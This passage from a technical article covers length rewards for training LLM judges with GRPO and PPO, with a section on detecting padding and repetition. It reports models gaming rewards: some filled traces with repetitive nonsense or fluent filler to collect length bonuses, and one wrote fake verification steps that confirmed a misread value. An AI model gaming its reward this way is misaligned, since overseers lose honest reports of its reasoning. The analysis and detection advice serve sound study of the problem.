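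The same thing happens with other small bonuses. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with a reward of +1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 for disagreeing. They then added a score based on the model's token probabilities, which could change the reward by at most 0.05, so every majority answer still received a higher reward than every minority answer. But they point out that when all the answers agree, the weight on the extra score approximately cancels in the normalization, and the score alone determines the advantages.

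One remedy is to omit the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. In the group of eight perfect verdicts, the advantages would then be +0.175 and −0.025, while in the mixed group they would be between +2.3 and +2.5 for perfect verdicts and about −2.4 for wrong ones. The bonus would stay as small relative to the verdict reward as its designer intended. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. A 0-or-1 verdict reward is sparse, but adding a length term makes it continuous.

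Another option is to multiply the verdict reward by a length score instead of adding the two. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that an added length term affects the advantage even when the task reward hardly distinguishes the outputs, whereas a multiplied one has less effect when the task reward is low. Multiplying solves this problem for groups where every verdict is wrong, but not for groups where every verdict is right, because multiplying the length score by 1 leaves it unchanged.

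### Reasoning before training in the Netflix study

The other experiment comes from Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, who worked with data from Netflix's recommendation system. Their judges look at one item and answer yes or no, and human annotators supplied the labels by applying the company's guidelines. There were four tasks:

- **Query Sensitivity:** whether a user's conversational query violates the sensitivity guidelines.
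- **Response Sensitivity:** whether a generated response complies with them.
- **Text Response Quality:** whether the text of a response adequately addresses the query.
- **ID Response Quality:** whether the catalog title in a response addresses the query.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Guessing at random gives at most about 0.5.

Before training anything, they compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that asked for reasoning first. They ran both on a leading proprietary chat model, which they don't name, and on two open models with 7 billion parameters:

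| Task | Proprietary: verdict only | Proprietary: reasoning first | Mistral: verdict only | Mistral: reasoning first | Qwen: verdict only | Qwen: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Sensitivity | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Response Sensitivity | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.561 | 0.520 |
| Text Response Quality | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.512 |
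| ID Response Quality | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.544 | 0.539 |

Reasoning helped Mistral on every task. It helped Qwen on two tasks but hurt it on Response Sensitivity, and it slightly hurt the proprietary model on two tasks. The remaining differences are smaller than 0.01, which is about the variation between runs that Dong and colleagues report. None of the models did much better than guessing on ID Response Quality, so those results are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

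Two further results count against longer reasoning on these tasks. The researchers had the proprietary model judge each Response Sensitivity item eight times and took the majority verdict, which scored 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it. They also tested a proprietary reasoning model at low and high effort. Going from low to high effort lowered its score from 0.895 to 0.874 on Query Sensitivity and from 0.882 to 0.863 on Text Response Quality, but raised it from 0.564 to 0.580 on Response Sensitivity.

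Dong and colleagues think that models with strong mathematical training apply a mathematical style of reasoning to questions of taste and tone, where it fits badly. Mistral, which is weaker at mathematics, would then be freer to use the space as a scratchpad. They may be right, but Mistral also started with lower scores on every task and so had more room to improve. Comparing two open models that differ in many ways can't show which explanation is correct.

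### How plain GRPO shortened the traces

The researchers next trained both open models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. They sampled eight outputs per prompt, trained for 400 steps and allowed up to 8,192 tokens. Mistral improved on all four tasks. Qwen improved on Text Response Quality, from 0.512 to 0.558, but got worse on the other three. On Query Sensitivity, its score fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Its traces on that task also shrank from about 300 tokens to about 170, with a sharp drop after roughly 70 steps.

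Dong and colleagues call this *reasoning collapse*. In their account, training favored short traces because guessing the label quickly earned the judge at least as much reward as reasoning at length. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, scored only 0.758 on the same task, and GSPO scored 0.762, so GRPO's length normalization is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower score.

At 170 tokens, the judge still writes a paragraph of reasoning, so "collapse" overstates the drop in length. Shortening doesn't have to reduce accuracy, either, as the Think-RM results show. The Netflix case looks different because the trained judge scored 0.749, almost exactly what untrained Qwen scored with no reasoning (0.748). That fits the idea that the remaining text had stopped contributing to the verdict.

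The lower score may also reflect a mismatch between the reward and the metric. The reward counts correct verdicts, while macro-F1 gives "yes" and "no" equal weight even if one is rare. On Query Sensitivity, the best trained judge had a macro-F1 of 0.851 and an accuracy of 90.6%, which is only possible if one label is much more common than the other. On such data, a judge that favors the common label can earn more reward while its macro-F1 falls. The study reports accuracy only for the best trained judge. Plain GRPO's accuracy would show whether training failed to increase correct verdicts or increased them while lowering macro-F1.

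JudgeLRM's traces grew longer, although it started from the same Qwen model. Its task may explain the difference. A yes-or-no verdict is easy to guess, but the judge in JudgeLRM earns the full reward only if it comes close to two scores, each out of ten, and its prompt asks for a detailed explanation of each step. The labels and token limits also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it does show that the starting model alone doesn't determine whether traces get longer.

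### Three ways to pay for length

To restore longer reasoning, Dong and colleagues tried three additions to Qwen's reward. In the formulas, r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the response, and T is a target length. They set T to 1,000 tokens and the weight λ to 0.0002.

- **Unconstrained bonus:** the reward keeps rising with length, whatever the verdict. The study doesn't print a formula.
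- **Target-constrained penalty:** r + λ × min(0, L − T), so that a response loses reward for every token by which it falls short of the target.
- **Conditional bonus:** r + λL if the verdict is correct and L is below T, and r otherwise.

| Training | Query Sensitivity: F1 | Query Sensitivity: tokens | ID Response Quality: F1 | ID Response Quality: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | about 300 | 0.539 | about 280 |
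| Plain GRPO | 0.749 | about 170 | 0.519 | about 150 |
| Unconstrained bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Target-constrained penalty | 0.760 | about 990 | 0.525 | about 950 |
| Conditional bonus | 0.851 | about 980 | 0.572 | about 960 |

With the unconstrained bonus, the judge filled the token limit with repetitive nonsense. This is unsurprising, since 8,192 tokens at 0.0002 each would earn 1.64, while a correct verdict earns 1. Models that solve problems can fail in the same way. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that rewarding long reasoning produced cyclic repetition rather than deeper reasoning in the later stages of training. A repetition penalty would target the loops, but the judge would still have an incentive to pad its output.

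The target-constrained penalty stopped the runaway growth in length, and the text became coherent. But Dong and colleagues describe the text as useless filler before a guess, and the scores support this description. On Query Sensitivity, the judge wrote about 820 more tokens than after plain GRPO, but its F1 was only 0.011 higher. It was still less accurate than the untrained model, which wrote less than a third as much.

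The conditional bonus led to traces of practically the same length and an F1 of 0.851. The two judges start from the same model and write nearly 1,000 tokens per verdict, but their F1 scores differ by 0.091. The number of tokens therefore can't explain why one is more accurate, and an auditor who looked only at trace length would have rated them the same.

### What the formulas reward

The two successful attempts at controlling length look like opposites, one a penalty and the other a bonus, but under GRPO they are nearly the same. The term min(0, L − T) equals min(L, T) − T. The "− T" takes the same amount from every output in a group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. What remains is a bonus for length up to the target, which goes to right and wrong verdicts alike. The following rewards assume that both runs used the same λ and T:

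| Output | Target-constrained penalty | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 170 tokens | 0.834 | 1.034 |
| Right, 980 tokens | 0.996 | 1.196 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Wrong, 170 tokens | −0.166 | 0 |
| Wrong, 980 tokens | −0.004 | 0 |

When the verdict is right and the output is below the target length, 810 extra tokens add 0.162 to the reward under either rule. The rules differ when the verdict is wrong. Under the penalty, a long wrong output gets a higher reward than a short one, and in a group where all eight verdicts are wrong, GRPO turns that small difference into full-size advantages. Cases where the judge's reasoning failed then strongly train it to write more. The conditional bonus gives no signal in such a group.

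That advantage doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. Dong and colleagues argue that tying the bonus to a correct verdict ensures that the judge uses the extra length to solve the task. But the judge gets the bonus whenever its verdict is right, even if the extra text didn't help. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time whether it writes 200 tokens or 980. Padding every trace with 780 tokens of filler would raise its average reward by 0.8 × 780 × 0.0002, or about 0.125, which is four-fifths of what it would gain if the bonus didn't depend on correctness. The improvement in F1 is therefore larger than the change in the formula would lead us to expect, and Dong and colleagues don't explain it.

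The formulas also don't quite match their descriptions. The target-constrained penalty is supposed to prevent endless generation, but it is the same for a trace of 8,000 tokens as for one of 1,000, so it only removes the reward for going further. Under the conditional bonus, a correct verdict earns almost 1.2 with 999 tokens but exactly 1 with 1,000, slightly less than it would earn with 10. The traces averaged about 980 tokens. If their lengths varied by even 50 tokens around that average, about a third of them would have lost the whole bonus. Either the lengths were remarkably uniform or the training code kept the bonus at its maximum for longer traces. The study's phrase "capping the bonus" fits the second possibility. The difference matters to anyone copying the method, because a sudden drop penalizes the few extra tokens that a hard case might need.

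A smoother alternative is a bonus that peaks at the target length. The blogger kalomaze trained a judge with GRPO using a bonus that favors reasoning of around 128 tokens and applies only when the verdict is correct. That target is close to JudgeLRM's threshold but about an eighth of Netflix's, which shows how little agreement there is on the right length to reward. Others have penalized long responses instead. *MR. Judge* (2025) gave no reward to any response over 1,024 tokens.

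### The controls that are missing

The Netflix result is the best evidence that a length bonus can help a judge, but it could have other causes. The most important missing comparison is with a judge that goes through the same GRPO training but gives its verdict without reasoning. Dong and colleagues mention that the model without reasoning improved faster during training, and they use this to explain the collapse, but they don't report its final score. If it also reached 0.85, generating the 980 tokens would use more compute with no benefit.

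The untrained judge already wrote about 300 tokens and scored 0.805, so the gain may have come from preventing the traces from shrinking, and the growth to 980 tokens may have added nothing. The study used only one target length, so its results can't show whether this is true. Training with a conditional bonus and a target of 300 tokens would help test it.

The choice of tasks also favors the bonus. Dong and colleagues report results for the three length rewards on Query Sensitivity, where reasoning helped untrained Qwen, and on ID Response Quality, where it made almost no difference. They give no such results for Response Sensitivity, which would have been the hardest test because reasoning had lowered Qwen's score there from 0.561 to 0.520. They also leave to future work whether the traces reflect how the judge reaches its verdicts, so the better judge's 980 tokens may contain plenty of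 filler too.

Missing controls are a wider problem in research on length rewards. *TRACE* (2026) reports that a model improved after training on grade-school mathematics with an accuracy reward plus a bonus for reasoning of more than 30 sentences. The paper presents this as confirmation that encouraging longer reasoning provides some benefit, but the accuracy reward could account for the whole gain, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on that reward alone.

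A developer considering a length bonus should first run the same training without it and check accuracy as well as length. If the traces shrink but accuracy holds, as with Think-RM, the bonus is unnecessary. If accuracy falls, a bonus that depends on a correct verdict is reasonable to try, alongside a verdict-only judge and at least two target lengths. The developer should also log the share of groups in which every verdict is the same, because in those groups the length term alone determines what the judge learns.

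## Detecting and preventing padding and repetition

You can't tell from a token count whether a judge checked the evidence a second time or wrote the same sentence forty times. Simple programs can find repetitive nonsense like the Netflix judge's output. Coherent filler, which another version of that judge produced, is much harder to detect because it reads like reasoning.

### Four kinds of padding

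| Kind | Example in a judge's trace | What catches it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | One sentence over and over, often until the token limit | A search for back-to-back copies, a count of repeated word sequences, the share of unfinished outputs | A check for blank lines |
| Newline or symbol run | Forty blank lines before the verdict | A cap on identical characters in a row | A count of repeated word sequences, if the code strips blank space first |
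| Repeated phrases | The same comparison three times, with other text in between | A count of repeated word sequences, the longest repeated passage | A search for back-to-back copies |
| Coherent filler | A new paragraph that restates the comparison in different words | Reading the trace, or testing whether the text affects the verdict | All the measurements above |

Most of the evidence on these comes from models that solve mathematics problems, where lucky guesses are much rarer than in judging.

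### When traces grow to the token limit

In the founding study, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Yeo, Tong and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained both models with PPO on 7,500 competition problems, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a context window of 16K tokens.

The reward had no length term, but both models' traces grew until they hit the length limit. An unfinished trace has no answer, so accuracy eventually fell to near zero. The share of unfinished traces leveled off before it reached 100%, which suggests that the limit had started to act as an implicit penalty on length, but the effect was too weak for accuracy to recover.

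Yeo and colleagues then designed a reward that depends on length and follows three rules:

- A correct trace earns more than a wrong one.
- A short correct trace earns more than a long correct one.
- A short wrong trace loses more than a long wrong one, which gives the model a reason to keep working on problems it is failing.

They call it the cosine reward, because it moves smoothly between two values along a cosine curve:

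R(L) = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / L_max)).

Here L is the length of the trace, L_max is the limit, r_start is the reward at length zero, and r_end is the reward as the length approaches the limit. Correct and wrong traces have separate values of r_start and r_end, and a trace that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty instead. Anyone copying the method should test the code at L = 0, because the function in the study's appendix swaps r_start and r_end if it receives them in the main text's order.

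With this reward, the Llama model's length and training accuracy became much more stable, and its scores on separate tests improved.

### What the cosine reward pays for

The result depends heavily on the four values. In one run, the reward for a correct answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, while a wrong answer received 0 at any length. Responses grew much longer, and test scores fell somewhat because the model finished within the context window less often.

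Two other runs followed the three rules. In both, the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0 with length. The reward for a correct answer fell from 10 to 9 in the first run and from 6 to 5 in the second. The model wrote longer traces in the second run, which Yeo and colleagues interpret as a trained aversion to risk. If a model is right with probability p, the expected reward for a very short answer is 10p − 10(1 − p) in the first run, which is positive when p is above 50%. In the second run it is 6p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 62.5%. A model that is 55% sure would therefore expect a negative reward for a very short answer in the second run and would do better to keep writing.

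The third rule also makes padding profitable. These are the rewards with correct answers at 10 to 9:

| Length, as a share of the limit | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 9.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 9.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 9.15 | −1.46 |

Suppose that a model pads a trace with useless text, lengthening it from a quarter of the limit to three quarters. The reward falls by 0.71 if the answer is correct and rises by 7.07 if it is wrong. If the filler doesn't affect accuracy, padding therefore raises the expected reward for any model with accuracy below about 91%. A judge with these settings and an accuracy of 80% would gain about 0.85 per trace. This is a strong reason not to copy the values into judge training without a separate defense against filler.

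### Repetition on hard problems

With enough training, the model exploited the reward by repeating itself to lengthen its traces on hard questions. It also wrote the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They saw more repetition when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic above, and needed a stronger penalty to counter it.

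Their penalty looks for repeated N-grams, which are sequences of N consecutive tokens:

1. Start at the beginning of the trace with an empty list of sequences.
2. Read the first N tokens and look for that sequence in the list.
3. If it is already there, assign a penalty to each of those N tokens.
4. Add the sequence to the list, move forward one token and repeat until the end.

The program doesn't penalize the first copy of a passage. Penalties from overlapping matches don't add up, because the program sets each token's penalty to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

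The penalty goes on the repeated tokens because a single deduction at the end wouldn't identify where the repetition was. A discount factor controls how much of a later reward or penalty reaches earlier tokens. With a factor of 1, a penalty counts in full against everything before it, including good reasoning. With a factor of 0.99, about 37% of the penalty reaches a token 100 positions earlier, and less than 1% reaches a token 500 positions earlier.

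Yeo and colleagues modified PPO so that the two rewards could have different discount factors. With the correctness reward at 1, they got these scores:

| Discount factor for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

Discounting the repetition penalty slightly gave the best results on three of the four tests, but the strongest discounting did worse than none on three, so the evidence for placing the penalty close to the repetition is modest. The correctness reward clearly has to apply across a long stretch of text. When both discount factors were 0.99, the MATH-500 score fell to 47.9, below the model's 50.4 before reinforcement learning. In such runs the model wrote "alternatively" more often and abandoned approaches too quickly. Counting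 that word is a poor test of reasoning quality, because it became rarer in one bad run and more common in another.

In the runs that compared the cosine reward with and without the repetition penalty, the penalty shortened traces and improved test scores.

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a developer would have to change the algorithm to penalize only the repeated tokens. It is simpler to penalize the whole trace, as *NPG-Muse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does with a model trained on graph problems. It subtracts 1 from the reward if any passage of at least 20 characters appears five times in a row. The paper uses this instead of a length penalty because long traces aren't always wasteful, and penalizing length could also discourage deeper reasoning. Length penalties can shorten outputs sharply. When *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) penalized overlong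 outputs from a medical model, the average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465.

The loop detector is narrow, though. It ignores four copies, and it ignores five copies if a few new words separate them.

### Rewards that pay wrong answers to be long

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tested a simpler length reward on mathematics. They added L / L_max to a score of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. Correct answers always earned more than wrong ones, but within each group, longer answers earned more than shorter ones.

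This lengthened responses more than the other four methods the researchers tried. More responses hit the length limit before finishing, and accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that better reasoning produces longer responses, not the reverse, and they recommend monitoring the share of completed responses during training.

Another method rewarded words such as "wait", "verify" and "however", up to a cap of 20 per response. It was the only one of the five that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy. The cap limits how much reward a model can get by padding its text with these words, but the model can still write "verify" without checking anything.

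Padding can also start early in training, even when the length target is quite low. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts and rewarded responses of 150 to 400 tokens. Some models padded their responses with newlines or repeated identical steps. The researchers warn that when this happens, training can collapse suddenly and never recover.

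The remedy has two parts. A response earns half the length reward from 100 tokens and the full amount above 150, which gives a model that writes very little a closer first target. A response with more than five newlines in a row gets no length reward. Only the staged thresholds address repeated steps. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, keeps both measures, but neither version includes before-and-after figures for them.

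The advantage formula may also have helped, because it divides by the group's standard deviation only when that is greater than 1. A small difference in length reward therefore stays small, even when every answer in the group is correct.

### A length reward that worked without correct answers

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the main counterexample in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They trained models on mathematics with GRPO without checking whether answers were right. The reward depended only on length and on whether the response contained a valid mathematical expression in the required box.

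A reward that ignored the answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three tests from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for a copy trained on correctness. More than half of the gap between the two comes from AIME 2024, where 6.6 points is two problems out of 30, so it is less impressive than it looks. Correctness training did better on the Llama and Mistral models and on the largest Qwen model, but the reward that ignored the answer still produced most of the improvement in every case.

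The likely reason is that the models could already produce correct answers before training. When Xin and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem, the untrained Qwen model got at least one right about as often as the trained ones on two of the three tests. Learning to finish with a properly formatted answer accounted for much of the early gain.

The length function helps to explain why the model didn't just pad. If x is the length as a share of the limit, the reward is 1 − (1 − 2x)² up to the halfway point and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² after it. The limit was 3,072 tokens, which gives these values next to the linear term from the R1-like study:

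| Length | Linear length term | Format-and-length study |
|---|---|---|
| 768 tokens | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,536 tokens | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2,304 tokens | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 tokens | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The linear term is largest at the point where a response gets cut off. If the program counts an unfinished response as wrong, that response gets a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, while a wrong answer of 300 tokens gets about −0.90. Under the other function, extra tokens start to reduce the reward at 1,536 tokens, well before the limit. The gain also flattens near the peak, with the last 336 tokens before it adding only about 0.05. And a response in the wrong format can never get more than 0, whatever its length.

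Xin and colleagues found that moving the peak to 40%, 60% or 80% of the limit made little difference. Moving it to 100% made lengths rise rapidly toward the limit and caused truncation, which the format rule alone didn't prevent. When they reproduced the linear reward, 52.9% of responses were unfinished by step 54.

Repetition, measured as the longest repeated passage's share of the response, fell sharply after about 15 training steps. It also fell in the correctness-trained model, mainly because both models stopped writing stacks of answer boxes, so the drop can't be attributed to the length function. Some repetition remained. In a problem about dog walkers, the model kept reaching x = 0, which the question rules out, and then wrote that it would solve the same equation step by step again.

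### Measuring repetition in a judge's trace

Here is an invented trace from a judge comparing two answers about Schrödinger's cat:

> Answer A confuses superposition with entanglement. Answer B is correct. Let me check again. Answer A confuses superposition with entanglement. Answer B is correct. So B wins.

If each word counts as a token, punctuation is ignored and N = 4, the trace has 27 words and therefore 24 four-word sequences. Seven of these repeat earlier sequences, starting with the second "Answer A confuses superposition" and ending with the second "Answer B is correct". The repetition ratio is 7/24, or 29%. The N-gram penalty would apply to the ten words of the second comparison but not to "Let me check again". The detector that needs five copies in a row would not flag any of the trace.

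Now compare a trace with the same verdict and the same number of words:

> Answer A confuses superposition with entanglement. Answer B is correct. On reflection, the first response mixes up two quantum ideas; its rival does not. So B wins.

All 24 sequences are different, so the ratio is 0%. Yet the sentence that begins "On reflection" adds no evidence. Both traces contain everything needed for the verdict in their first ten words, but continue for another 14 before stating it. Penalizing the N-gram ratio in training would favor the second trace over the first, and could teach a judge to paraphrase its padding.

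A program that compares the meaning of sentences might catch this paraphrase, but it would miss filler on a new subject, such as a paragraph about why physics matters. It would also miss false checking. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a model trained by imitation misread 21% on a chart as 14%, then wrote careful-looking verification steps that confirmed 14% without going back to the chart.

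Sinha and colleagues do measure one aspect of content, using a program that extracts the numbers a response cites and checks whether each is within 5% of a value in the chart's data. On one set of unfamiliar charts, 26% of the numbers cited by the imitation-trained model failed this check, compared with 18% for their own model. An auditor could adapt this method to check whether a judge's quotations appear in the answers. This would expose invented quotations, but a judge could still pad its trace with accurate quotations that are irrelevant to the verdict.

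Repetition measures also produce false alarms. A careful judge may quote the same sentence twice, or use the same headings for both answers. Removing quotations and fixed headings before calculating the ratio should reduce these false alarms, as should using sequences longer than four words on real traces.

### A monitoring routine

1. **Measure the starting judge.** Before reinforcement learning, calculate the repetition ratio, the longest repeated passage and the longest run of one character on a fixed set of comparisons. Read some of the traces to learn how much repetition is normal for this prompt.
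2. **Repeat the measurements at every checkpoint,** next to the share of unfinished outputs. Look at the worst 5% as well as the average, and check most often in the early steps, when the chart models ran into trouble.
3. **Separate easy comparisons from hard ones.** Sort them by how often the starting judge was right. Yeo and colleagues found the repetition on hard questions, so a rise there is an early warning even if the overall ratio is flat.
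4. **Keep one measurement out of the reward.** If the reward penalizes repeated N-grams, use the longest repeated passage or a comparison of sentence meanings for monitoring. A judge may learn to avoid whatever the reward measures.
5. **Read the traces that pass.** Choose comparisons where the trace has grown since the last checkpoint but the repetition measures haven't moved. Mark where the judge first had enough evidence for its verdict, then look for anything new after that point. Coherent filler is most likely to be here, and the way to confirm it is to test whether removing the text changes the verdict.
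6. **Fix the incentive before adding a penalty.** If padding appears, stop the run and return to a checkpoint from before it began. Check whether the reward pays wrong verdicts to be long, or pays most near the token limit, and correct that first. A repetition penalty on top of such a reward still leaves the judge better off writing filler, as long as it never uses the same words twice.

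## Testing whether longer reasoning makes a judge more accurate

A reasoning trace without repetition or obvious filler may still not make the verdict more accurate. To find out whether longer reasoning helps, a developer has to vary how long the judge reasons and measure whether its accuracy improves. Such experiments show large gains in mathematics and code, and smaller, less reliable gains elsewhere.

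### Why existing traces can mislead

It's tempting to skip the experiment, take the verdicts a judge has already given, and check whether the long traces were right more often than the short ones. This goes wrong because judges write more about hard cases. Suppose a judge has handled 100 easy comparisons and 100 hard ones:

| Comparisons | Short traces | Right | Long traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
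| Easy | 80 | 76 (95%) | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Hard | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 86 (86%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

Long traces did better than short ones on both easy and hard comparisons, but they look 18 points worse overall because most of them were about hard comparisons. Long traces can also look good when their length didn't help, for example if a judge writes most about mathematics, where a check gives a definite answer, and least about matters of taste, where people disagree.

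Comparing several traces about the same pair controls for difficulty, but an error can still be the cause of a long trace. For example, a judge may make a mistake early on and then write 600 tokens trying to make sense of the result. Only an experiment that sets the length can show whether length itself affects accuracy.

### Three ways to set the length

One option is to turn reasoning on and off in the same model. Many open models, including the Qwen3 family, have a switch for this. The weights are the same in both modes, so a difference in accuracy comes from the mode, not the model's size or training. The test can show whether reasoning improves accuracy, but not whether 2,000 tokens are better than 300. The outputs in "off" mode also need checking, because the model may still write an explanation before its verdict.

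Another option is to run one judge under several token limits, say 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and plot its accuracy. The curve can show where extra tokens stop helping or start to hurt. But a judge cut off at 500 tokens may not have reached the second answer yet, unlike one that has learned to finish in 500. A rising curve is therefore good evidence that interrupting this judge lowers its accuracy, but much weaker evidence that a judge trained to be brief would do worse.

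A developer can also train separate judges on traces of different lengths. This design takes the most resources and is closest to the choice a developer faces, since each judge learns to work at its own length. Hong and colleagues did this for Think-RM, comparing training on the longest correct traces with training on the shortest, and the longest gave better results. But longer traces also differ in content. They may include a check that the short ones lack, and that check, rather than the length, could explain the improvement.

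Whichever design a developer uses, they should test both versions of the judge on the same pairs and report how many verdicts changed in each direction. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, only the reasoning version is right on 60 and only the short version is right on 40. The reasoning version leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point. If the counts were 160 and 140, the lead would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be 1.7. Several of the differences below are about 2 points, and most papers don't give these counts.

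### The same model with and without reasoning

The clearest case for reasoning comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning on and off, using the same prompt for both modes and showing each pair in both orders. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when reasoning was on:

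| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +19.1 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +18.8 | +10.1 | 2.2 times |
| 1.7B | +6.6 | +13.5 | +0.1 | +21.1 | +10.3 | 1.8 times |
| 4B | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 | +10.5 | 1.8 times |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 20 points at every model size in RewardBench's reasoning category, which is all mathematics and code. In the other categories, the gain depended on the model. The 4B model got 95% of the ordinary chat pairs right without reasoning, which left little room for improvement. The 0.6B model scored below 50% on Chat Hard in both modes, which suggests that it was too weak to judge those pairs however long it reasoned. Jayarao and colleagues write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap between the modes, but in their figures the gap is larger in the reasoning category at 1.7B and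 slightly larger there at 4B.

They also counted how often each mode of the 4B model was right when the other was wrong. On Chat Hard, reasoning changed 22.5% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so reasoning made little net difference. In the reasoning category, the counts imply a gain of about 15 points, but the accuracy figures give 19, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

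Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent, from 83% to 91% when the two answers switched places and from 74% to 83% when another model padded the worse answer. In the second case, a longer trace made the judge less easily swayed by a longer answer. On a sample of the same kind of test in 23 languages, average accuracy rose by 8.9 points, again with no improvement on ordinary chat.

### Why the cost looks so low

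The ten-point gain took less than twice the compute, but that ratio depends on what counts as compute. Jayarao and colleagues count the arithmetic operations for the whole job, including reading the question and both answers. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 tokens and then writes 100 without reasoning or 1,000 with it. Reasoning makes it write ten times as much, but the total number of tokens it processes rises only from 1,100 to 2,000, a ratio of 1.8.

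A model usually takes longer to write than to read, because it can process a prompt in parallel but has to produce its output one token at a time. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens instead of operations and found that reasoning used about six times as many for the same 4B model and about nineteen times as many for the 1.7B model. These larger ratios are more relevant to a developer who pays by the output token or whose training run can't continue until the judge returns its verdicts.

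### A fairer opponent

A judge trained to give verdicts directly is a stronger alternative to a reasoning judge than a model with its reasoning switched off, because training might make it good at judging without reasoning. The Netflix study didn't compare a reasoning judge with one trained this way, but *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) does.

The work trained judges with GRPO on a large set of labeled pairs, starting from Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 otherwise, with no length term. It also trained a second set of judges, called DirectJudge, from the same models and data to give the verdict with no explicit reasoning. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and, in the last row, agreement with the human labels in PandaLM:

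| Test | 7B: verdict only | 7B: reasoning first | 32B: verdict only | 32B: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| RewardBench average | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| PandaLM | 70.3 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

Judges that reason are still far ahead in mathematics and code, by 10.5 points at 7B and 7.4 at 32B, but their average lead on RewardBench is only 2.0 points at 7B and 0.8 at 32B. Without the reasoning category, the verdict-only judges are slightly ahead, with 80.4% against 79.6% at 7B and 90.2% against 88.8% at 32B. On Chat Hard, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score by almost 19 points but lowered the 32B judge's score by 4.

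One explanation is that reasoning and training partly provide the same benefit. An untrained judge may need to spell out what makes an answer good, while a trained one has already learned this from examples. Comparing the two studies can't show whether this explanation is right, because they used different models. PandaLM also provides some evidence for reasoning, which still gained 2 to 3 points on its human-labeled pairs of general instructions. Even so, a developer who reports only the untrained comparison is likely to overstate how much the traces help.

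Reasoning can also help a judge that gives numerical scores. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, had Qwen3-14B rate, at each step, how close a software agent was to finishing its task. They measured error as a distance based on the correlation between the judge's scores and the true progress, where 0 is perfect. Turning reasoning on cut the error from 0.542 to 0.371 on simulated science experiments, from 0.403 to 0.356 on online shopping and from 0.395 to 0.370 on household chores. In terms of correlation, that is a rise from about 0.41 to 0.72 on the science experiments and from about 0.69 to 0.73 on the chores. The science tasks require several steps of cause and effect, which may be why reasoning helped most there.

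### Raising the limit on one judge

*Reward Reasoning Model* also includes the best-known test of token limits on a judge. It tested trained judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on RewardBench, using several limits on reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose with the limit at all three sizes.

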